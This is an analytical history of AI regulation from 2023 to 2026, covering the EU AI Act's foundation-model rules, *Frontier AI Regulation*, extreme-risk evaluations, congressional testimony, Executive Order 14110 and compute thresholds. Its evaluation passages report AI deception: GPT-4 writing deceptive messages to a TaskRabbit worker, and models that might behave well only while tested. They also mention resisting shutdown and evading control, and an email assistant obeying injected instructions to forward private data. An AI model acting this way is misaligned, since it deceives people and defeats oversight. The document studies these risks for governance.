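The next day, researchers at the Stanford centre that had coined the term published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which assessed existing companies against Parliament's text. They identified 22 requirements for foundation models in the text and kept the 12 that an outsider could judge from public information: three on data, two on computing, four on the model itself and three on its deployment. They scored companies from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48.

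They applied the scales to ten providers and their main models. The two lead authors scored every provider separately, and the whole team then settled the differences. The two sets of scores were reasonably consistent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A court or regulator might still have read the draft differently, and the team said it was not offering a formal legal interpretation.

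BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project and the company Hugging Face, came first with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, as Tech Brew (2023) reported. Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous each scored below 10, according to Techzine's *Research*.

Most providers scored poorly on copyrighted training data, energy use, risk mitigation, and testing. Parliament's draft also required them to explain any risks they had left unmitigated, and none of the ten did. Providers that released their models openly scored well on data and computing, where EleutherAI, a nonprofit, got 19 points out of 20. Providers that kept their models on their own servers did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 got 11 out of 12.

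Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. Taking the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement gave a total of 42. Each probably scored well partly because of how it released its models, and one company cannot release a model both ways at once, so this total is a little generous. Bommasani and colleagues also thought that many providers could reach the high 30s or 40s with plausible changes. But they acknowledged leaving out some of the most demanding requirements, so the scores understated how hard full compliance would be.

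A low score mostly meant that a company had published little. Claude's result, for example, does not show that Anthropic had neglected safety, because the team could not see work the company kept private. Press coverage was less careful. Axios ran the headline *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), although the rules were not yet law. The article did quote one of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, who said that without such disclosure nobody could tell how risky some of the models were.

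The press covered the study within days, but there is little evidence that it changed the law. Members of the Stanford team later wrote that they had "extensively engaged with EU legislators" in the following months, but that claim concerns their access to legislators, not their effect on the Act. Their main recommendation was greater transparency, yet the final Act required less transparency to the public than Parliament's draft had.

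### From one rule for everyone to two tiers

In the trilogue, according to Lenhart and colleagues, Parliament defended public disclosure for all foundation models. The Council preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct because it feared that binding rules would hold back new European firms. The Commission proposed heavier duties for models with high-impact capabilities. Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, proposed an enforcement plan on 7 November 2023. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the plan would make the Commission the sole supervisor of certain duties, let it demand access to a model, and require it to test "high-impact" models adversarially, by deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

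That month France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without penalties, and wanted the law to focus on how people use AI. FLI replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that voluntary codes would make the Act a "paper tiger" and that controls had to begin with the developer. The dispute was again about whether the law should cover a model before anyone gives it a purpose, a question the Slovenian text had raised two years earlier.

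The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour marathon. All providers of GPAI models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though many open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates it on other grounds, such as its number of users.

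The Stanford centre had published its own compromise proposal near the end of the talks. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) later compared it with Parliament's draft and the final law. The paper counted 25 requirements for general-purpose models in the Act. Most were disclosures to governments or to companies further down the supply chain, and only one, the training summary, was to the public. The Stanford proposal and the Act both had two tiers and a near-exemption for some models. But Stanford wanted to assign models to the upper tier by demonstrated market impact, which the Act uses only as an alternative to compute. The Act's requirements also leave out Stanford's proposals for independent auditor access and a way for users and other outsiders to report harm.

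Spain's plan for "high-impact" models came out before the centre's compromise proposal, so the match on tiers is weak evidence that Stanford supplied the idea. Stanford has a somewhat better claim through the June study, which had already suggested reserving some extra disclosures for the most influential providers. But the study took that suggestion from the EU's own Digital Services Act, which puts special duties on very large online platforms and which officials in Brussels would already have known.

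### Why Parliament's version did not survive

In an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, Wang (2025) credits smaller European companies with the change. Wang used process tracing, reconstructing the decision step by step and checking whether the evidence at each step fit a suspected cause. The evidence included draft laws, company position papers, records of lobbying meetings and news reports.

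In Wang's account, large American companies lobbied heavily before June 2023 but failed to move the legislators. The EU's position softened after Mistral of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany joined the lobbying and won over their own governments. Wang says they succeeded because they had channels of access that foreign companies lacked, officials found their technical information more credible, and they shared the EU's wish for technology of its own. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

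The timing fits that account, but national governments were reluctant long before these companies joined in. The Council had circulated a full exemption in 2021 and put off the difficult decisions in 2022, and Mistral was not founded until 2023. Parliament's draft was also only its opening position, so some of the apparent retreat between June and December is the ordinary result of bargaining with the Council. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, blamed the large technology companies. They also wanted lighter rules, so the final text alone cannot show whose lobbying worked.

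Wang also overstates how much weaker the rules became. The thesis describes the December deal as merely encouraging self-regulation for most general-purpose models, but the lower tier carries binding duties. The maximum fine also rose, from 2 per cent of worldwide turnover or €10 million in Parliament's draft to 3 per cent or €15 million in the Act. Mistral did not stay below the upper tier for long either, since Epoch AI's estimates put its Mistral Large model above the compute threshold by August 2024.

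The most plausible reading is that France, Germany and Italy made Parliament's uniform duties impossible to pass, and that the European companies strengthened an objection that their governments were already inclined to make. Tiered duties were then an obvious compromise, because Parliament kept binding rules and most European developers avoided the heaviest ones.

### Is "systemic risk" too vague?

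The compromise relied heavily on a new phrase. Under Article 3, a systemic risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The standard therefore changes whenever a more capable model appears.

Lenhart and colleagues find the words "specific to" particularly confusing. Discrimination and manipulative design can affect millions of people, but both have occurred in much simpler software for decades, so it is unclear whether discrimination by a leading chatbot is "specific to" its advanced capabilities. People involved in drafting the Code of Practice argued over this. Some scholars also object that general-purpose models of every size cause misinformation, bias and privacy violations, so the upper tier misses many of the models responsible.

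The vagueness has annoyed both those who fear that serious risks will go unchecked and those who fear that the Act will cover small organisations that merely use a model. Lenhart and colleagues repeat an example from later work by Boine and Rolnick, in which a teacher uses a language model to grade students. Grading is a high-risk use, so the teacher or the school might count as the provider of a high-risk system and have to complete the required paperwork. This problem comes from the Act's original rules about a system's purpose, and the new tiers did not remove it.

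The case for broad wording is that legislators cannot list the risks of models that do not yet exist. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that, in American law, a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court, but an agency can update its own definition much faster. A legislature can get some of both advantages by enacting a general test and letting an agency fill in the details. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add benchmarks as the technology develops. Gstrein and colleagues think this sort of flexibility may have been the deciding factor for legislators when they defined general-purpose AI.

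The compute threshold works well for deciding which models are in the upper tier, because a developer can estimate its training compute in advance and know roughly whether its model will qualify. It is less useful for deciding which risks the developer must then assess. For instance, the number of operations used in training doesn't determine whether discrimination should be one of those risks. The negotiators left much of that decision to the Code of Practice, which in Lenhart and colleagues' view added some clarity but did not end the dispute.

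## 2023: the case for regulating frontier developers and its route through testimony

On 6 July 2023, 24 researchers published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), which argued for regulating only the most capable models. Three weeks earlier, the European Parliament had voted to put duties on every provider of a foundation model. The researchers wrote mainly with the United States in mind. They used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control.

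They did not think any model then in use had reached that point, but they thought regulators should assume the next generation might. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a law. Some of them would have preferred to cover any model that surpassed existing ones, because a regulator could apply that test without first deciding whether the model was dangerous.

### Why they wanted rules before release

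The argument starts from the difficulty of knowing what a new model can do. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can improve abruptly, as researchers had seen with unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Others doubted that such jumps were real, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the dispute. Their case also rested on the abilities models gain after release, when customers fine-tune them, connect them to search engines, or find that simply asking for step-by-step reasoning gives much better answers. A test before release can therefore miss what people will be doing with the model six months later.

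Released models are also hard to make safe. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of an assistant that reads a user's email. If an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to forward private data, the assistant may follow them. Developers often cannot tell harmful uses from harmless ones, since a company writing advertisements and a propagandist need the same skill.

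Finally, capabilities spread because running a trained model costs far less than training one. When Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work suggested that such imitations fall short of the original. Thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it.

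For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation to begin during development. Rules about use, like those in the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, can bind a hospital or an employer but do little to stop a criminal who has a copy of a model's weights.

### Standards, information and licences

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation: safety standards, information for regulators, and ways to make developers comply.

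AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives would help write the standards, which governments could later make binding. The paper suggested initial standards under which developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably they can control it, let outside experts test it, base the release decision on the results, and monitor it after release. Suppose an assistant could help design vaccines but could also, without strong safeguards, predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity. Its developer might release it with identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning. If an assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

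Regulators would get information through voluntary disclosure, mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protections. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a government's files on frontier models would attract spies, and said officials should therefore collect only what they clearly needed.

On *compliance*, they thought self-regulation was a useful start but probably not enough. A supervisory authority could investigate developers, publicly name those that broke the rules, fine them, or bar them from the market.

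Licensing was the most far-reaching option. A licence to release a model would work much like the approval of a new drug. The paper also considered a licence to develop one, because a model can cause harm before release if it is stolen or used internally. The United States has precedents for licensing development. Anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, and most laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023. They would reserve it for activities where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate.

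### How to test for extreme risks

All of this depended on tests that were only starting to exist. Two months earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had described what those tests should measure and when developers should run them. It used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption. Seven of its 21 authors also worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

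Shevlane and colleagues distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests, for instance, whether a model can break into computer networks, manipulate people, help to build a weapon, or copy itself onto other machines and pay for them. An *alignment evaluation* tests whether the model would use such abilities harmfully, such as by pursuing goals nobody gave it or resisting shutdown. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it had the wrong goals. The developer would then need very strong evidence of good behaviour and very strong controls on misuse before releasing it.

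The testing would follow the model through its life:

1. *Before training*, the developer tests earlier and smaller models and tries to forecast what the large one will be able to do.
2. *During training*, it repeats the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, it pauses, changes the training method or settles for a weaker model.
3. *Before release*, its own evaluators, outside researchers and independent auditors all examine the model. A regulation could set a minimum time for this.
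4. *After release*, it widens access gradually, watches for unexpected behaviour, tests again after major updates, and withdraws the model if necessary.

Shevlane and colleagues added that a model could need testing even if the company used it only internally, to help its engineers write code.

A few such tests had already taken place. ARC Evals, which later became METR, checked whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread copies of themselves. During its test, GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model steers an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word.

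A regulator learns more from a dangerous test result than from a reassuring one. Testers can miss an ability by asking in the wrong way. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed how much step-by-step prompting improved its performance. A model may also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, and developers may train a model to pass, as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues listed these problems themselves but still advised governments to set up formal reporting of results, require outside audits of highly capable models, and make clear that developers should not deploy models posing extreme risks.

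### What 51 experts agreed on

Also in May 2023, seven researchers at GovAI published evidence that people in the field supported such measures. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied (55.4 per cent). The survey contained 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

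On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6 per cent disagreed. Agreement reached 98 per cent, or all but one of those who answered, for pre-release risk assessments, dangerous-capability evaluations, outside audits of models, restrictions on how customers use them, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anderljung and colleagues cited the survey's finding that 93 per cent thought companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The least popular idea was that companies should notify one another before releasing powerful models.

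Company employees were more favourable overall than academics, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. They seemed less keen on telling a government before a release (0.5 against 1.5), but that difference was not statistically significant in a sample of 25 company employees and 13 academics.

The near-unanimity is less significant than it seems. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. They also suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, since it is easier to support "audits" than a particular auditor with particular powers. The statements were about what companies should do, so a respondent could agree with all 50 and still oppose making them law. GovAI later reported that the results circulated widely among policymakers in the EU and UK, but this does not show that the results influenced policy.

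### Objections to regulating the frontier

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors. Eight listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab among their affiliations, and a ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. A sceptical reader could see companies helping to design their own supervision. Anderljung and colleagues noted that not every listed author endorsed every claim. They also worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate its regulator. They recommended independent experts, a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had supervised, and detailed advice from academics and civil society before any government adopted the proposals. These safeguards would protect a future regulator from company influence, but they do not address the suspicion that companies had already influenced the proposals.

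Licensing raises a more specific problem because it protects companies that already have a licence. A large developer can pay for lawyers, testers and secure buildings, while a start-up may run out of money waiting for approval. In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Anderljung and colleagues thanked for his feedback, argued that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. Their paper had acknowledged that this could happen and suggested subsidies for smaller developers, action against abuses of market dominance, and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. It also argued that rules for a few expensive models would make things easier for the smaller firms that build products on them. That argument is reasonable for those firms, but it doesn't address the problem for a new company that wants to train its own frontier model.

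Others objected that speculation about catastrophe distracts from discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes. The AI Now Institute and its allies had stressed such harms in the debate over the EU's AI Act. Anderljung and colleagues replied that governments should urgently address current risks, that frontier rules would complement this work, and that several of their proposed standards also suited existing models. They did not say which risks a legislature should prioritize if it had time for only one AI bill.

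Like many critics, they also worried that early rules might lock in the wrong requirements. Anderljung returned to this problem with colleagues at GovAI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which recommends that regulators begin with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and write more specific rules as they learn.

### How congressional testimony works

Research usually enters a hearing through a witness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committee staff choose witnesses in consultation with committee leaders, executive branch officials and people prominent on the issue, and the chair sends the formal invitations. In nearly all Senate committees, the minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day.

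A witness must generally submit a written statement at least a day before speaking. Committees seldom limit its length, so it can contain footnotes and proposals that the witness never mentions aloud. Staff may put a copy or summary in the senators' briefing books, along with suggested questions. At the hearing, the witness gives a short oral version, and some committees then allow each senator only five minutes of questions.

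The Congressional Research Service explains in a companion guide that senators often send witnesses more questions in writing after a hearing. The committee may print the answers with the written statements. The House follows a similar practice. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2023), the record of a hearing that December, lists written questions from Representative Gerry Connolly to Ross Nodurft, who represented a technology industry group.

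### The paper in the Senate and the House

On 25 July 2023, less than three weeks after *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It was the Judiciary Committee's fifth hearing on AI that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). Amodei described a six-month study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts on whether AI could help people misuse biology.

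Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, linked to *Frontier AI Regulation* from a page of proposals that included licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, registration of models trained above a set amount of compute, and documentation of safety at each stage of development. Elsewhere he went further than the paper, calling for bans on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe. He also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and Noam Kolt, who had worked on both papers, gave him feedback on the testimony.

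In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed testing by independent bodies and a licensing regime for high-risk AI development among the ideas gaining support in both parties. He had read the witnesses' statements, which may have reinforced his view, but he presented the list as building on an earlier hearing. Anderljung and colleagues had cited a Senate hearing of 16 May in their discussion of licensing, so Congress was discussing the idea before their paper came out. A citation of the paper is therefore poor evidence that it introduced the idea to Congress.

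The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, was more worried about who would benefit. He said "the true nightmare" would be a future in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI, and he entered into the record a newspaper article about the toll on workers who had filtered harmful material for ChatGPT. He and Blumenthal still published a legislative framework that September that included licensing by an independent body. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it a "strong and positive step", according to *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*. His support did little to calm fears that licences would suit the largest companies. Congress did not enact the framework.

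The House citation came on 6 December, at the hearing where Nodurft also spoke. Hammond (2023), in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond*, cited the paper in a footnote to a sentence calling focused attention on the risks of AGI "fully justified". Hammond was an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological development. He did not discuss the paper's building blocks, and most of his statement urged the government to adopt AI faster. The first lesson the House Oversight Committee drew in its summary, *U.S. Must Not Stifle AI Innovation in Establishing Guardrails for Use* (2023), was that the White House had taken too little advice from industry.

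GovAI is therefore right that witnesses cited the paper before both chambers. The citations are one link and one footnote, and they show that two witnesses found the paper useful.

Between September and December 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties also held nine "AI Insight Forums", where senators met company executives, academics, union leaders and civil-society groups. The forums were closed to the public and press, though many participants published their written statements. Anton Korinek, an economist and a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, took part on 1 November and addressed AI's effect on jobs. GovAI describes this as testimony, although the forum was not a committee hearing. The organisers' policy roadmap of May 2024 left most legislation to the Senate's committees and did not propose licensing frontier developers.

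### What Executive Order 14110 required

By then the White House had acted without Congress. In July 2023 it obtained voluntary promises on testing, security and transparency from seven AI companies, and on 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require regular reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", as Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, according to the legislative summary site LegisTrack. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. The order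 relied for its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence.

A developer that filed its reports could still release any model it liked. The order carried out part of what Anderljung and colleagues had proposed:

| Proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Define the models by their dangerous capabilities | Yes, for weapons, cyberattacks and evading control, but not for disinformation |
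| Give regulators information about development | Yes, through reports on training, weights and large clusters |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Partly: developers had to report red-team results |
| Write safety standards | Partly: the federal standards agency, NIST, had to write testing guidelines |
| Have outside experts test the models | No duty on developers |
| Base release on the test results | No |
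| Protect whistleblowers | No |
| License release or development | No |

The paper and the order match most closely in the definition. Anderljung and colleagues wrote of models evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order, as Hammond quoted it, covered models that permit such evasion "through means of deception or obfuscation". Two groups are unlikely to have chosen such an unusual phrase independently. The order also set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure the paper had offered as an example.

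This is good evidence that the paper's language reached the people who drafted the order, but it does not show how. An official may have read the paper, someone may have advised on both texts, or both may have borrowed from an earlier document. The order cites no sources, though press reports later credited RAND staff with a part in it. The evidence is weaker for the reporting duties, because disclosure to a regulator is standard in many industries and the companies had already promised the White House some testing and information-sharing.

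### What the revocation ended

Hammond had praised the order's focus on a few very large models, though he wanted Congress to guard against "mission creep". Others in his political camp thought the order had gone too far. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". Members complained that parts of the order lacked a basis in statute, according to *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*, a summary of the hearing by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The summary calls the order "a clear example of executive overreach".

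In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports from frontier developers, and no federal statute imposed the same duty. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after the order, stayed open and became CAISI in June 2025.

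In June 2026 Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before release. An earlier outline would have given officials 90 days with each model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the order explicitly rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement. Because participation is voluntary, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

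## 2023 to 2026: using training compute to decide which models a law covers

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the federal reporting duty for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25. Researchers have argued about these thresholds since governments first set them, and much of the debate is about whether a compute threshold should measure a model's risk or only identify models that someone should examine.

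### Counting the operations

Outsiders usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that each parameter requires for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the error takes about four more.

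The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The result is almost four times the EU's line and a little over a third of the American one.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these N should count only the parameters used. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion on each token, N should be 100 billion. Using the full trillion would overestimate the compute tenfold, which could wrongly put the model above either threshold.

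Which operations should count is also debatable. The AI Act's preamble includes the generation of synthetic training data and any fine-tuning before release, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler, then researchers at GovAI, recommended counting only pre-training in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They pointed out that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. Customers also fine-tune the same model many times, so the count would never be complete. Their advice is now weaker in one respect, because developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it much of what it can do in science and programming. If a company used as much compute for that stage as for pre-training, Heim and Koessler's method would leave out half the total.

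### What it costs to cross each line

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, converted both thresholds into dollars in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumed that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour and runs them in 8-bit arithmetic, at about 2,000 trillion operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so he counted only 40 per cent of that speed, which gives 2.88 × 10^18 useful operations per chip per hour. He then added 50 per cent for bugs and failed runs.

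| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 3.47 million | 34.7 million |
| Rental at $2 an hour | $6.9 million | $69.4 million |
| With 50 per cent added for failures | $10.4 million | $104 million |

At his price of 80 cents an hour for the older A100 chip, 10^26 operations would cost about $119 million, before any allowance for failures.

Clark's $10.4 million is well below the European Commission's estimate of tens of millions of euros for the same 10^25 operations. He left out staff, data and experiments, and he assumed 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 runs about half as fast in the 16-bit arithmetic that many developers used, which would double his figure to about $21 million.

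Clark concluded that few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but many had spent $10 million, and he predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. His own company stood to be regulated under both thresholds, but his arithmetic is easy to check, and later counts of models support the general direction of his prediction.

### Who chose 10^25 and 10^26

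*Frontier AI Regulation* had given 10^26 as an example three months before the executive order adopted it. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. The order did not explain either threshold or name anyone who had suggested it.

Negotiators chose the AI Act's figure of 10^25 in the closed trilogue at the end of 2023, and the Act does not include an explanation of why they chose that number. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found that none of the policies using thresholds had justified its choice of number.

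People sometimes credit both thresholds to Epoch AI, which maintains the best-known public database of training compute. This is plausible, because an official could easily have used the database to pick both. In Epoch AI's data, as GovAI researchers later used them, four models had passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2023, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25. The EU's threshold would therefore have covered the leading models of the time, while the American one was just above them.

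But the fit is weak evidence that Epoch AI's data shaped the thresholds. Powers of ten are obvious places to draw a line, and an official with only a rough estimate for GPT-4 might have chosen the same ones. The database has also grown since 2023, so negotiators may have seen different figures. The documented links between Epoch AI and the EU threshold come later, and they don't show where the number came from. The Commission cited the group when it explained the cost of reaching 10^25, and Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla co-wrote a 2025 study for the Commission. Neither the executive order nor the AI Act credits Epoch AI, so its role in choosing the thresholds remains unproven.

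Even if officials did use those data, they could have learned from the database only how large existing models were, not at what size a model becomes dangerous.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a crude measure of risk, but defended it as a way to decide which models a regulator should look at first.

Their argument starts from *scaling laws*, the observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, or error in predicting text. More compute generally means lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. More people are also likely to rely on it, so a failure could do more harm.

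Other measures track risk more closely, but compute has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it with little effort before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model or count its users. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer bought without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which partly defeats the purpose of evading the law. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts most small firms.

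Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to help regulators identify risky models and to make companies put enough resources into understanding them. They thought it should not normally determine which safeguards a model needs. Suppose two developers each train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. Both would notify the regulator and run dangerous-capability evaluations. If only one model could help a novice make a pathogen, only that model would need strict controls on biological questions. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer could drop them if testing showed they were unnecessary.

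The executive order and the AI Act mostly fit this description, since crossing either threshold led to reporting, testing and security duties rather than a ban. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Heim and Christoph Winter, takes a similar position, treating compute as an initial trigger for closer scrutiny. Heim worked on both papers, so they are not independent endorsements.

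### Hooker's case against compute as a measure of risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, thought the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objected mainly that the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. Developers get more from the same compute when they remove duplicates from the training data, choose better examples or improve the training method. They can also let a finished model work longer on each answer, which may greatly increase what it can do without adding to its training compute.

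She gave examples of small models outperforming much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, on a public leaderboard. The comparison somewhat overstates her point, because she compared parameters and the legal thresholds are set in training operations. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers about 3.5 trillion, so the formula gives roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for the Llama model and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon therefore had about 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. That difference is still large enough to matter, since the EU and US thresholds are only a factor of ten apart.

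Hooker also doubted that anyone could say how much training compute makes a model dangerous, because researchers have a poor record of predicting when particular skills will appear. Regulators will have more models than they can handle if a threshold is too low, and none if it is too high. In mid-2024 no released model met the US threshold, while models far below the US and EU thresholds were producing toxic text and leaking private information from their training data. Hooker thought governments should state which future risks justified assigning scarce expert staff to larger models.

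Her last objection was that companies could game a law that does not say exactly which operations count by choosing a favourable counting method. She suggested that the threshold could move automatically to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year. Governments could also replace compute as the sole test with an index that combines several measures of performance.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised real problems but misunderstood the purpose of thresholds. This is a fair reply to her examples of harmful small models, because other laws can deal with discrimination or privacy whatever a model's size. It is weaker against her point about changing efficiency. When a threshold is used as a first filter, testing will clear harmless models above it, but nobody is required to test the models below it, so dangerous ones can go undetected. Heim and Koessler acknowledged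 that efficiency gains would weaken the link between compute and risk, but expected this to happen gradually.

### How many models will cross the lines

In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two trained with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a GovAI project, forecast how those numbers would grow.

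They worked in four steps:

1. They projected the total compute available for AI. One source suggested growth of 3.4 times a year and historical data suggested 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced a rate of about 4.1.
2. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years. The rest would go to experiments and to running finished models.
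3. They assumed that the largest training run each year would take somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent of the training total.
4. They divided the total among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023 about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median forecast, followed in brackets by the range that contained 90 per cent of the results. The first two columns of forecasts are running totals, and the last counts only the models released that year.

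| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

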